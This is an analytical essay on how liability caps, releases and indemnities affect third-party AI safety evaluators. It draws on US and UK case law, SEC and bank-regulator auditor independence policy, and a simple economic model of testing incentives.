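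Companies can still limit their liability for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the breach violates no separate duty. Suppose an evaluator promises 500 tests but knowingly runs only 300 because its staff are busy. It might keep its cap if it admits the shortfall. If it reports that it ran all 500, the developer can allege fraud, and the cap will not apply to that claim.

The phrase "violation of law" could become more important as legislatures regulate AI audits. Liu describes a California appeal in which the court refused to enforce a clause that barred damages for violating a state welfare law. If a statute sets duties for evaluators, a California court might refuse to enforce a developer's release even for a negligent breach of those duties.

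The closest precedent to an AI evaluation is *Food Safety Net Servs. v. ECO Safe Sys. USA, Inc* (Manella, 2012). ECO Safe hired Food Safety Net, a testing laboratory, for about $10,000 to compare its ozone-based equipment for washing produce with a chlorine rinse. The laboratory contaminated lettuce and tomatoes with three kinds of bacteria. In five of the six combinations of produce and bacteria, the bacteria were relatively sparse before washing, and the laboratory found no significant difference between ozone and chlorine. A restaurant chain then decided not to use the equipment. ECO Safe did not pay for the study, the laboratory sued for its fee, and ECO Safe countersued for negligence, breach of contract and fraud.

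The laboratory's contract excluded lost profits and consequential damages. The court enforced that exclusion against the company's contract and negligence claims. The exclusion could not have barred a valid fraud claim, but the company failed to establish one.

### Contracts that affect the public

The court applied a test from a hospital case to the laboratory's alleged negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1963), Hugo Tunkl had entered a charitable research hospital at UCLA and signed a release covering its employees' negligence. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the release because the contract affected the public interest. Justice Tobriner listed six characteristics of such contracts and held that a contract need have only some of them.

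| Characteristic | How it applies to a safety evaluation for a developer |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Probably yes |
| The service is very important to the public, and often a necessity for some people | Important to the public, but a necessity for the developer only if customers, insurers or the law demand a report |
| The provider offers the service to anyone who qualifies | Mostly no, because evaluators work with a few selected developers |
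| The provider has far more bargaining power than the customer | Usually the reverse |
| The provider uses a standard contract and offers no extra protection for a higher fee | Usually no, although a large consultancy might do this |
| The customer or its property is under the provider's control | Partly, if the evaluator holds data or a copy of the model |

Under this test, a court would probably enforce a release that a large developer gives its evaluator. Tobriner wrote that no public policy opposes a voluntary deal in which one party accepts a risk in return for something. The developer could argue that the public depends on the evaluation, but the release doesn't affect the public's own claims, and most of the test's characteristics concern the customer that gave up its rights.

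A nonprofit evaluator should not expect special treatment when the test does apply. The hospital argued that paying claims would divert money from research, and that experimental treatments might not yet have fixed standards of care. The court replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take into account that the work was experimental.

### Reasonableness in the UK

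English law does not recognise gross negligence as a separate tort, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Gross negligence and reframing a type of loss*. When a contract uses the term, courts typically take it to mean negligence more serious than the ordinary kind. A developer that does not want its evaluator's liability cap to cover gross negligence should therefore write that exception into the contract.

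The main statutory limit is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other negligent losses only if it proves that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. When a term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers what resources the protected party could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance. A small evaluator that no insurer would cover can therefore justify a cap more easily than a large consultancy with a generous policy. Either would have a good case for enforcing the cap against a developer that negotiated it with its own lawyers.

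*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) shows how the Act applies to inspectors. A surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender did not notice that a chimney had lost its support. When the buyer sued, the surveyor relied on a disclaimer. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because the buyer had little bargaining power, the task was not difficult, and surveyors could insure themselves. An AI evaluator's disclaimer to outside readers could face similar scrutiny, though testing a frontier model is much harder than valuing a house.

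The Act has less effect on indemnities and on international contracts. It does not generally stop a developer from promising to cover third parties' claims, because the third parties keep their rights. Its main controls do not apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, so a US developer and a US evaluator could not gain those protections by choosing English law.

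### When an indemnity undermines a statute

An indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact, so courts have less reason to object to it than to a release. In *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), New York's highest court held that public policy bars an indemnity only for harm the protected party caused intentionally. Michigan is stricter. In *DaimlerChrysler Corp v Motion Industries Inc* (2006), an appeals court there described indemnities for gross negligence as void. Many states also have statutes against certain indemnities in construction contracts.

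Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity against liability that a legislature imposed to encourage care. The best-known example involves an underwriter, a firm that sells a company's new shares to investors. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), investors won damages over an offering document that omitted material facts. The underwriter, Blair, had known about the omissions and tried to recover under an indemnity from the company. Judge Kaufman, writing for a federal appeals court, held that it could not.

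The lower court had reasoned that the Securities Act makes underwriters liable alongside directors, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission already opposed indemnities for directors. The appeals court added that the money would ultimately come from the company's shareholders, so an indemnity could make investors bear the cost of a deception of investors.

After Blair paid the judgment, the courts divided the loss among the wrongdoers by ordering the company and its president to contribute a third each. The indemnity would instead have moved all of Blair's share to the company.

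*Globus* concerned actual knowledge, but later courts extended its reasoning to negligence, holding that Congress meant the securities laws to deter negligence as well as deliberate violations. *Alexander & Baldwin, Inc. v. Peat, Marwick, M. & Co* (1974), a case against auditors, supports this view. *Eichenholtz v. Brennan* (1995) involved a company raising money for a racetrack. The company had promised to indemnify its underwriter, and investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, according to Quimbee's study brief on the case. Section 11 can make an underwriter liable without proof that it knew of a misstatement, though the underwriter has a defence if it investigated with reasonable care. The appeals court found no right to indemnity because such a right would conflict with the policy of encouraging underwriters to be diligent, according to Lexplug's brief on the case.

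An AI evaluator could come under this rule if a developer sold shares to the public and named the evaluator, with its consent, as an expert in the registration statement. An ordinary negligence claim by a hacked hospital does not rest on such a statute, so a court would have to extend *Globus* considerably to strike down an indemnity for that claim.

Legal fees may need separate treatment. In *Donaldson Lufkin & Jenrette Securities Corp. v. Star Technologies, Inc* (Lehner, 1991), underwriters argued that federal policy does not forbid an indemnity for defence costs. This argument is strongest when the evaluator wins the case, because there was no wrongdoing to deter.

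Courts have applied similar reasoning to anti-discrimination law, but there it can protect the adviser. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a property company had settled claims that its apartment buildings were inaccessible to disabled people, and sued its architect to recover the cost. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that an owner has less incentive to comply with the law if it can pass on all its liability. The court also rejected contract and negligence claims that would have had the same effect.

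*Rolf Jensen & Associates v. District Court* (2012) involved work closer to an audit. The owner of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas had hired Rolf Jensen to advise on disability access, and the consultant had agreed to indemnify the owner. Federal investigators later found violations, and the Supreme Court of Nevada held that the owner could not recover the cost of the repairs from the consultant.

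Suppose a company hires an evaluator to check a recruitment model for bias against women. The evaluator carelessly misses the bias, and the company has to pay damages to rejected applicants. Under these decisions, the company might recover nothing from the evaluator, even if the contract contained a full indemnity and no cap, which would in effect give the evaluator a release that the parties never negotiated.

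Not all courts go that far. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a city to seek an indemnity for disability-access violations to the extent that its contractors' own wrongdoing had caused them. All three cases concern buildings and disability, so applying them to bias audits is an inference. *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), a Supreme Court case on employment, gives that inference some support. The Court held that federal employment discrimination law did not entitle an employer to make unions share its liability, but the employer had no contractual indemnity.

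### Three failures by an evaluator

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example has both a liability cap equal to its $400,000 fee and an indemnity from the developer. It carelessly tests the model only in English, although a competent evaluator would have tried several languages, and honestly reports what it did. Courts in New York and California would very probably enforce both clauses, because the rule for ordinary negligence is well settled and the cases about the fur dealer's alarm and the laboratory's produce tests are closely similar. An English court would probably find a negotiated cap reasonable.

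The outcome is less certain if the evaluator's staff discover that its software is recording crashed tests as safe answers but neither fix it nor tell the developer. After *Abacus*, the developer would have a strong argument that this is gross negligence. A full release would then probably fail in New York and California. A $400,000 cap would probably fail in California too, since Liu treats caps and releases alike, but the court decided that point only for wilful injury. Whether the cap would fail in New York depends on questions that *Part 60* left open. The indemnity might survive in New York but be void in Michigan.

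If the evaluator signs a report it knows is false, the cap will not protect it from a fraud claim in any of these places. The indemnity would probably fail as well. *Globus* is strong authority against it where the securities laws apply, and section 2773 of the California Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that they know is unlawful when they do it. Where neither applies, a court would have to decide whether the false report amounts to intentional harm. If the developer's managers had asked for the false report, the developer could hardly claim that the evaluator had deceived it, but the outsiders could still claim that they had been deceived.

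If a court refuses to enforce the indemnity, those outsiders could be worse off, because nearly all of what they recovered in the worked example came from it. They would then need a claim against the developer itself.

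## Why do US audit regulators forbid them?

US regulators object to indemnities and releases for financial auditors because they believe an auditor with little to lose from a bad audit is likely to do worse work. They have held this view since 1941. They based it on judgment and did not first measure whether protected auditors perform worse, a question that later studies of audit quality took up. Their rules do not bind AI evaluators, but anyone who wants to ban such clauses in AI testing will probably start from those rules.

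### The SEC's policy

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the accounts that listed companies publish and decides which accountants are independent enough to certify them. The SEC's *Plaintiff's Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a court brief, traces the agency's policy on indemnities to Accounting Series Release 22, of 14 March 1941. The SEC rescinded that release when it moved the policy into its Codification of Financial Reporting Policies, which it created in 1982 to collect its accounting positions.

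The codified text, reprinted in the Federal Register, describes the case that prompted the policy. A company's board approved a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The board also promised to indemnify every accountant who had certified any part of the statement against "any and all losses", except those from the accountant's own wilful misstatements or omissions. An accountant who was merely careless would therefore have paid nothing.

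The SEC decided that an accountant with such an indemnity was not independent. It reasoned that the indemnity removes or greatly weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of the problems in an audit. The accountant might settle for less thorough procedures, and might then fail to appraise the results with professional skill. AI evaluators make similar decisions when they choose how many languages to test a model in, or judge whether a strange result is a software fault or a dangerous capability.

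Protecting an auditor from lawsuits might make it careless. It can also compromise the auditor's independence, probably because the client pays the auditor and can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. The fear of a lawsuit gives the auditor a reason to resist the client, and it loses that reason if the client removes the fear.

The SEC can find that an auditor lacks independence without proving bias. Under its Rule 2-01(b), it is enough that a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC's lawyers therefore argue that an indemnity creates a conflict of interest even if the auditor never invokes it. They also quote a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

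An indemnity may also give an auditor a stake in the client's survival, because the auditor may need the client's money. The SEC does not mention this conflict when it discusses indemnities, but its staff object to large unpaid audit fees for much the same reason. The staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) explains that an accountant who is owed a large overdue sum may appear to have a direct interest in how well the client does. An evaluator that relied on an indemnity from a struggling developer would have a similar reason to hesitate before publishing a report that could cause the company to fail.

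The staff's best-known answer on indemnities, dated 13 December 2004, is on the same page. The staff said that the SEC's view had not changed, and repeated that an accountant with an indemnity for its own negligence is not independent. They added that a firm's independence would also be impaired if its client promised to "release, indemnify or hold harmless" the firm from liability and costs resulting from knowing misrepresentations by management.

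The codified text dealt with an accountant's immunity for "his own negligent acts", while the 2004 answer also covers a client's promise to pay for losses caused by its own managers' lies. This addition matters because an auditor can follow every professional standard and still sign false accounts if a finance director forges invoices and lies to the auditor about them.

The staff's answers represent the views of the Office of the Chief Accountant and are not rules. The page states that the Commission has "neither approved nor disapproved them". Auditors accused of breaking the policy have relied heavily on that disclaimer. Neither the codified text nor the 2004 answer mentions liability caps.

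### The bank regulators' advisory

The five agencies behind the 2006 advisory supervise banks and credit unions, and use audits to plan their inspections and judge whether an institution is sound. They told these institutions not to sign three classes of clause in audit letters, all of which they called "unsafe and unsound":

- a promise to indemnify the auditor against claims by third parties;
- a promise to release the auditor from claims by the institution itself;
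- a limit on the remedies available to the institution.

Liability caps fall into the third class, so the advisory covers clauses that the SEC's texts do not mention.

The agencies made one exception, allowing a bank to give up its right to punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate for a loss. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US accounting body, had argued that such a waiver does no harm if the auditor still has to pay for actual damage. The agencies took the question "under advisement" and allowed the waivers in the meantime. They did not allow banks to indemnify auditors against punitive damages won by third parties.

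They also accepted clauses that send disputes to arbitration or waive a jury trial, as long as the agreement includes none of the forbidden limits. An arbitration clause changes who decides a claim, but does not by itself reduce what the auditor owes.

One clause the agencies found in audit letters limited liability to losses that occurred during the periods the auditor had examined. A client usually has no claim until it receives the audit report, after the period has ended, so the clause could have eliminated the auditor's liability without appearing to. An AI evaluator could get the same result by accepting liability only for losses during the weeks of testing, since most of the harm from a missed flaw would come after release.

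The advisory applies to audits of financial statements and of the internal controls behind them, even if the institution is unlisted or the law doesn't require the audit. It does not apply to software consultants, legal advisers or accountants hired to review loans, and an institution's own auditor may accept a cap for work other than the audit. AI evaluation could be divided similarly. An evaluator that privately advises a developer's engineers resembles a consultant, while one that publishes a verdict on a model's safety is closer to an auditor.

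The agencies addressed the advisory to banks' directors and managers, who could face supervisory action for signing a forbidden clause after 9 February 2006. The agencies did not require banks to cancel existing engagement letters. A regulation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the five agencies, also makes a bank's audit committee responsible for keeping the clauses out (Grier 2022, *Limited Liability Provisions in Audit Engagement Letters*). Grier, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported that regulators had recently noticed the clauses becoming more common again.

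### Price, supply and client fraud

The agencies received 44 comment letters on their 2005 draft. Most financial institutions and their trade groups supported it, and most auditors opposed it. The auditors described the clauses as ordinary business tools for sharing risk and limiting the cost of disputes. They argued that making them carry more risk would raise the economic cost, and that nobody had shown it would improve audits.

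Most commenters expected audit fees to rise, but their estimates of the increase ranged from "insignificant" to "dramatic". A few expected no change, because many auditors had long worked without such clauses. More than half worried that fewer auditors would be willing to audit banks, and a few predicted that some banks would give up voluntary audits.

The agencies replied that any extra cost did not outweigh the need to protect banks. They also pointed out that most of the audit letters they had reviewed did not limit liability, so a ban was unlikely to drive many audit firms away. This is their best evidence, because it shows that many audits were already done without such protection. It is weaker evidence about the banks whose auditors had insisted on protection, since those banks may have been riskier clients and their auditors might have been the first to leave.

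The agencies expected few banks to drop voluntary audits, because audits are good practice and regulators strongly encourage them. The advisory gives no figures to support this prediction. It would also be harder to rely on in AI, where most evaluations are voluntary and confidential contracts hide how many evaluators already work without protection.

The auditors' most sympathetic argument concerned fraud by the client. Managers are responsible for what they tell an auditor, and a determined liar may be impossible to catch. Several commenters thought it fair for a company to pay when its managers had knowingly deceived the auditor. Some added that the clause would discourage managers from lying.

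The agencies answered that catching such lies is part of the job. Auditing standards require an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether caused by error or fraud". An auditor protected against management's lies might become less sceptical and accept managers' statements without checking them. The agencies wanted a court or similar body to decide afterwards whether a deceived auditor should pay, based on whether it had followed the standards, instead of letting the contract settle the matter in advance.

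An AI evaluator could make the auditors' argument more strongly. A financial auditor can ask banks and customers to confirm what a company's managers say, but an evaluator may have to take the developer's word that the model it tested is the one the developer will release. When an evaluator can check little of what the developer says, an indemnity against the developer's lies can't reduce its checking by much.

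Some commenters denied that contracts affected the quality of audits. They said that peer reviews, inspections and disciplinary action by state boards already kept standards up. Others asked the agencies for evidence that the clauses did any harm, or for examples of banks that had lost money because of them.

The agencies gave no examples. They acknowledged that it is "inherently difficult" to show that an auditor's circumstances affect its state of mind and, in turn, its work. But they wrote that they "cannot wait for proof of harm" before issuing guidance, because their task is to reduce the risk of loss, not just react to losses. They were also concerned that an auditor might cut corners unknowingly, which would be especially hard to prove.

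That is a reasonable way for a bank supervisor to act if the precaution costs little, and the agencies had some reason to think it did. But it leaves the main factual question unanswered. The agencies did not try to classify the harm as a loss of independence or a loss of performance, since either would make an audit less reliable.

### The accountants' own rule

The AICPA was more permissive than the SEC about indemnities for client fraud. Under its Ethics Ruling 94, an accountant's independence was not impaired if a client promised to release and indemnify the accountant for liability and costs resulting from management's knowing misrepresentations. In September 2005 the AICPA proposed a new interpretation under which most of the clauses covered by the agencies' advisory would impair independence, but had not adopted a final version when the advisory appeared.

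The AICPA's code also takes account of what a client's regulator allows. According to Grier, a member who accepts one of these indemnities or limits from a regulated financial institution is disqualified from auditing it. The AICPA lists this rule under "acts discreditable" to the profession. The SEC's lawyers say members must also follow any SEC interpretation on indemnities that applies to their client.

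The difference between the regulators and the AICPA therefore matters most for private companies outside banking. Under Ruling 94, an accountant auditing a private software firm could accept an indemnity against lies by the firm's managers and still count as independent. The SEC would object to the same clause if the firm were listed. Accounting bodies in some other countries go further than the AICPA and permit caps on auditors' liability.

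| Source | Indemnity for the auditor's own negligence | Indemnity for management's knowing misrepresentations | Cap on the client's actual damages | Client's waiver of punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC policy (1941, codified 1982) | Destroys independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SEC staff answer (2004) | Destroys independence | Impairs independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
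| Bank regulators' advisory (2006) | Unsafe and unsound | Unsafe and unsound | Unsafe and unsound | Allowed |
| AICPA Ethics Ruling 94 | Not covered | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board adopted many of the AICPA's existing rules as interim standards, including Ruling 94. Its interim standards therefore permitted a clause that SEC staff said would impair an auditor's independence. PCAOB staff wrote in 2006 that the ruling had "no practical effect" on audits of public companies, because the stricter SEC position prevailed.

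### MusclePharm and the cost of lawyers

Elliot Berman audited the 2010 and 2011 accounts of MusclePharm, a listed company that sold sports supplements. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2016) describes three clauses in the letters that Berman wrote for the company to sign. In two of them, MusclePharm agreed to release and indemnify Berman's firm for liability and costs resulting from known misrepresentations or fraud by MusclePharm's management. In the third, it agreed to pay the firm's reasonable costs in legal proceedings arising from the audit, including the cost of answering a subpoena.

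SEC staff alleged that Berman had read the 2004 answer before drafting the letters, and that the firm had answered "no" in both years when its own forms asked whether any indemnification might impair its independence. After the SEC began to investigate MusclePharm, the firm required the company to pay about $272,000 towards the firm's costs.

Berman & Company's *Respondents' Motion for Summary Disposition* (2016) says that the SEC was trying to punish an auditor over such clauses for the first time. It argues that the codified policy covered only indemnities for an auditor's own negligence, and that Ruling 94 expressly allowed protection against management's lies. It deals separately with the costs clause, which did not use the words "hold harmless". According to the motion, the firm had relied on that clause to recover the cost of producing documents and testifying in an investigation of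 its client, before anyone had accused the firm of anything.

A securities defence lawyer made a similar case for Bloomberg BNA in 2016. The lawyer conceded that indemnifying an auditor against liability might undermine its independence, but denied that repaying its legal costs would. Answering a subpoena can be very expensive, and an auditor cannot predict the bill when it sets its fee. The lawyer warned that without a costs clause, many auditors would refuse some clients, and some public companies might struggle to find an auditor.

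This distinction works well when an auditor is only a witness. If investigators want to know what a company's managers told the auditor, reimbursing the auditor for testifying does not excuse a careless audit. In MusclePharm's case, though, the SEC's staff alleged that they had directly questioned Berman about whether the audits were good enough. The client was then paying part of the auditor's cost of answering questions about its own work. A contract could treat these situations differently by covering the cost of testimony about the client and requiring the auditor to repay the money if a court or regulator later finds it at fault.

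The staff also accused Berman of poor auditing, including in its handling of a related-party disclosure. The brother of MusclePharm's marketing chief ran the company's largest customer, and Berman had allegedly concluded that the accounts must disclose the relationship. The company disagreed. Berman gave way in return for a memo and a letter setting out management's position, but wrote that it was "a huge deal for me to let this go". If managers had knowingly lied in that letter, the indemnity would have required the company to cover the resulting liability and costs. The letter could therefore have protected Berman financially, even though Berman should have been checking its claims.

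The SEC did not allege that the indemnity caused Berman to give way, and wanting to keep a client could explain his decision equally well. The case settled in January 2017. The order, as the SEC's lawyers later quoted it, found that the firm had lacked independence because of its indemnification provisions. The SEC suspended Berman and the firm but allowed them to apply for reinstatement after two years. The charges also covered several failures in the audits themselves, so the length of the suspension does not show how seriously the SEC took the clauses. No court ruled on whether repaying legal costs counts as an indemnity.

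### Prager Metis

The SEC brought a much larger case on 29 September 2023, when it sued the accounting firm Prager Metis and its California affiliate in federal court in Florida. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2023), the firm signed 87 letters containing indemnities between December 2017 and October 2020. The letters covered 62 audits, 11 examinations of client assets held by investment advisers, and 144 reviews, which are lighter checks of interim accounts. The 62 clients included 54 companies that had issued securities, and the firm earned more than $3 million from the work.

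As many as 77 of the letters contained the same indemnity clause. It required the client to indemnify Prager Metis against judgments, fines, settlements and legal costs from third-party claims if these resulted, directly or indirectly, from inaccurate or incomplete information the client supplied "and not any failure on our part to comply with professional standards". As many as 14 letters contained a broader clause about managers' knowing misrepresentations, which did not require the firm to have met professional standards.

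The SEC alleged that Prager Metis ignored repeated warnings. A new partner told senior colleagues in January 2019 that the indemnity could impair the firm's independence, and another new partner raised the matter that June. The firm signed 51 more letters with indemnities after the first warning. It removed the clause from its template in December 2019 but didn't tell staff why, and six more letters with indemnities followed. One of them came after PCAOB inspectors told the firm in September 2020 that such a clause broke the SEC's rule.

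Prager Metis said it had always been independent and that the allegations arose only from old template language it had never enforced (Prentice, 2023, *US SEC charges FTX's former auditor over independence violations*). Its lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case because the SEC had not alleged actual bias. The SEC replied that it did not need to allege bias, and that the quality of the firm's audits was a separate question.

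In February 2024, Judge Robert Scola wrote that the firm "may make a strong case against a per se rule", meaning a rule that every indemnity destroys independence, whatever its scope. But Scola added that the firm had not addressed the specific facts the SEC alleged, according to Flook in *Judge Rejects Audit Firm's Bid to Halt Discovery in SEC Independence Case*.

On 29 May 2024 Scola refused to dismiss the case. The warnings from the two partners and the PCAOB counted against the audit firm, as King & Spalding explains in the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss SEC Claims for Independence Violations* (2024). Scola also rejected the argument that an indemnity is harmless if it excludes the auditor's negligence. The judge wrote that such an indemnity may still impair independence if it leaves the auditor with less incentive to investigate its client's statements thoroughly.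 A judge has to assume the allegations are true at that stage, and the parties settled before they were tested at trial.

The two firms agreed to pay $1,205,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of Final Judgments* (2024) divides this into $1 million in civil penalties and $205,000 in repaid gains and interest. The repaid gains were about $177,000, less than 6% of the fees. The firms promised not to recover the penalties from an insurer or anyone else. The court entered final judgment against the main firm on 3 October 2024, and the SEC censured it on 12 November, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (2024).

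News reports often gave a larger figure. The SEC (2024) announced a total of $1.95 million, but $745,000 of that settled a separate case about the firm's audits of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed. In that case, the SEC accused Prager Metis of negligence, including a failure to assess whether it had the skills and resources to audit FTX, but did not blame an indemnity.

An indemnity clause meant to protect an auditor from private lawsuits can also give the plaintiff an argument. In 2015, a Florida court granted partial summary judgment against the auditor in a lawsuit that a trust for the failed mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker had brought against PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to the SEC's lawyers, the court found that the auditor lacked independence because of prohibited indemnification language.

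### Did the staff rewrite the policy?

Critics of the Prager Metis case argued that SEC staff had created a new ban without following the steps US law requires for a new rule, including asking for public comment. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, pointed out that Rule 2-01 contains thousands of words on independence but never mentions indemnification. The SEC had amended the rule four times since 2004 and could have added a ban each time.

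The article also argued that the staff had "radically expanded" the old policy. The codified text deals with immunity for an auditor's own negligence, while the main Prager Metis clause applied only if the auditor had met professional standards, so an auditor that did careless work could not collect under it. In the article's view, such a clause gives the client a reason to provide accurate information without weakening the auditor's own incentives.

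The SEC had a good answer to the argument that Rule 2-01 doesn't mention indemnities. The rule states that it does not list every threat to independence, and its general standard covers the rest. In 2016 the SEC used that standard in a case against Ernst & Young over an auditor's close personal relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, which the rule doesn't list either. The SEC could also show that its objection to indemnities was public and decades old.

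The critics have a stronger case against extending the ban beyond negligence. The SEC's lawyers cited the codified text as proof that indemnities in general impair independence, but that text's reasoning concerns negligence. The wider position comes from the 2004 answer, which the Commission never approved. Scola responded that the guidance did not claim to be definitive. That meant Prager Metis could not treat gaps in the guidance as permission, but it also makes the guidance a weak basis for an absolute ban.

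Both sides are partly right about the clause. If an auditor loses its indemnity whenever it breaks professional standards, the indemnity gives it an extra reason to follow them. But the Prager Metis clause also covered settlements, and parties usually settle without anyone deciding whether the auditor was careless. The firm could have settled a claim, insisted that it had met the standards, and billed its client, who would then have had to pay or prove that the firm had not met them. The critics also wrote that all 87 letters contained this conditional clause, but the SEC counted at most 77. The clause about managers' lies had no such condition.

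A developer and an AI evaluator could avoid part of this problem by having a neutral expert decide whether the evaluator met the agreed standard before the developer reimburses a settlement. That standard would have to be specific enough for the expert to apply. Financial auditors have detailed standards, but AI evaluators would have to write much of theirs into the contract.

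## Does an indemnity or cap remove the reason to test carefully?

The SEC's case against indemnities rests on the assumption that they save an auditor money it would otherwise have lost. In the worked example, an indemnity saved the evaluator money only when combined with a cap. A simple model of the evaluator's choice shows how much protection it takes before careful testing costs the evaluator more than it saves.

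### A model of the choice

Suppose the same evaluator can test the developer's model in two ways. A basic test leaves a 4% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw the evaluator missed. A thorough test cuts that chance to 1% but costs the evaluator an extra $100,000, perhaps to hire testers who speak more languages. The fee is $400,000 either way, because the developer cannot tell which test it is getting.

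Some further assumptions keep the arithmetic simple:

- Every missed flaw costs the developer $20 million and outsiders $50 million, and always leads to successful claims against the evaluator, even if it tested thoroughly.
- The evaluator cannot lose more than it owns.
- It cares only about money, and treats a 1% chance of losing $6 million like a certain loss of $60,000.
- It has no reputation or licence to lose, and nobody will prosecute it.
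- Courts enforce every clause as written.

Thorough testing lowers the chance of a miss by three percentage points. The evaluator therefore pays for it only if

0.03 × (what the evaluator would itself pay after a miss) > $100,000,

which means that it must have more than about $3.3 million at stake.

| Evaluator and contract | Evaluator pays after a miss | Expected saving from thorough testing | Tests thoroughly? |
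|---|---|---|---|
| $6m in assets, no clause | $6.0m | $180,000 | Yes |
| $6m in assets, $4m cap on all exposure | $4.0m | $120,000 | Yes |
| $6m in assets, $400,000 cap on all exposure | $0.4m | $12,000 | No |
| $6m in assets, full indemnity and release | $0 | $0 | No |
| $1m in assets, no clause | $1.0m | $30,000 | No |

Under a cap on *all* exposure, the developer limits its own claims and also agrees to pay whatever outsiders win above the cap. Likewise, the full indemnity in the table comes with a release.

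Whether a cap removes the reason to test carefully depends on its size. A $4 million cap removes a third of the evaluator's exposure, but it still tests carefully. A cap equal to the $400,000 fee removes nearly all of the evaluator's reason to be thorough. The parties would have to set the cap at a little over eight times the fee to keep the evaluator careful.

Real evaluators have more than two options, so even a high cap can lead them to skip some checks. Suppose a final check would cost $25,000 and cut the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluator with $6 million at stake would run the check because it would reduce expected losses by $30,000. Under the $4 million cap, the reduction would be only $20,000, so the evaluator would skip it.

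Assuming that every miss leads to a claim overstates how strongly liability encourages careful testing. A flaw might never cause harm, or nobody might connect the harm to a report written a year earlier. If fewer than about 56% of misses led to a claim, even the evaluator with $6 million and no protection would choose the basic test. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish wrongdoers who escape detection from those who cannot pay, two problems that earlier economists had treated as one. Courts could in principle make up for undetected misses by awarding higher damages, but this would give no further reason to test carefully to an evaluator that would already lose everything it owns.

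The calculation also assumes that a careful evaluator may have to pay when it misses a flaw, which is too harsh. In theory, an evaluator loses a negligence case only if it was careless, so a careful one should pay nothing. Thorough testing then removes the whole 4% risk of paying, and the threshold falls from $3.3 million to $2.5 million. Shavell (1986) proved more generally, in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that a negligence rule can keep people careful at levels of wealth where strict liability, which makes them pay regardless of fault, would not.

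That advantage depends on courts recognising careful work, which is hard when experts disagree about how to test a model. It may also depend on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell treated care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking can reverse when care costs money, as most AI testing does. In the two-option model here, negligence still gives the lower threshold.

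### One clause without the other

In this model, capping only the developer's claims doesn't change the evaluator's incentive to test thoroughly as long as outsiders can still take its whole $6 million, because thorough testing still saves the evaluator $180,000. The same is true of an indemnity without a cap or release.

This result weakens if outsiders often have no valid claim. Suppose the contract caps the developer's claims at $400,000 and outsiders can sue successfully after only some misses. The evaluator stays careful if outsiders can sue successfully after more than about 52% of misses. Below that share, its average loss from a miss falls under $3.3 million and the cap starts to affect its testing.

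The effect of a cap can therefore depend on the law on outsiders' claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Cardozo set the rule for New York that a negligent auditor was not liable to creditors and investors with whom it had no contract, unless its conduct amounted to fraud or their relationship was almost contractual (Goldberg, 1988, *Accountable Accountants*). Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". From 1983, courts in a minority of states began to let outsiders sue if the auditor could have foreseen that they would rely on the audit.

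Suppose the only outsiders harmed by a bad AI evaluation are investors who relied on it. Where courts follow *Ultramares*, a liability cap equal to the fee would leave a merely negligent evaluator with $400,000 at stake, so it would choose the basic test. In a state with the broader rule, the evaluator would have $6 million at stake under the same contract and would test thoroughly.

This may help explain why *The Effects of the Extant Clauses Limiting Auditor Liability on Audit Fees* (Louis, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) found lower fees but no evidence of worse financial reporting where auditors had limited their clients' claims. *Auditors multi layered liability regime* concludes that the optimal level of deterrence is impossible to assess when claims by several groups interact in this way.

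### Evaluators with too little to lose

The evaluator with $1 million chooses the basic test even though no clause protects it. Shavell's paper explains why. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. Raising damages above what they own therefore gives them no more reason to be careful.

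In the model, a miss causes $70 million of harm. Thorough testing costs an extra $100,000 and prevents an average of $2.1 million of harm, 21 times its cost. The small evaluator gains only $30,000 of that benefit, which is less than the extra cost, so forbidding indemnities and caps would not change its decision.

Competition could make this worse. An evaluator with $6 million that expects to be liable has to charge $160,000 more than the cost of a basic test: $100,000 for the extra work and $60,000 for the remaining 1% risk of losing everything. The small evaluator runs the basic test and needs to add only $40,000 for its 4% risk of losing $1 million. It can underbid the more careful evaluator by $120,000, and a developer that cannot judge the quality of a test may well choose the lower bid.

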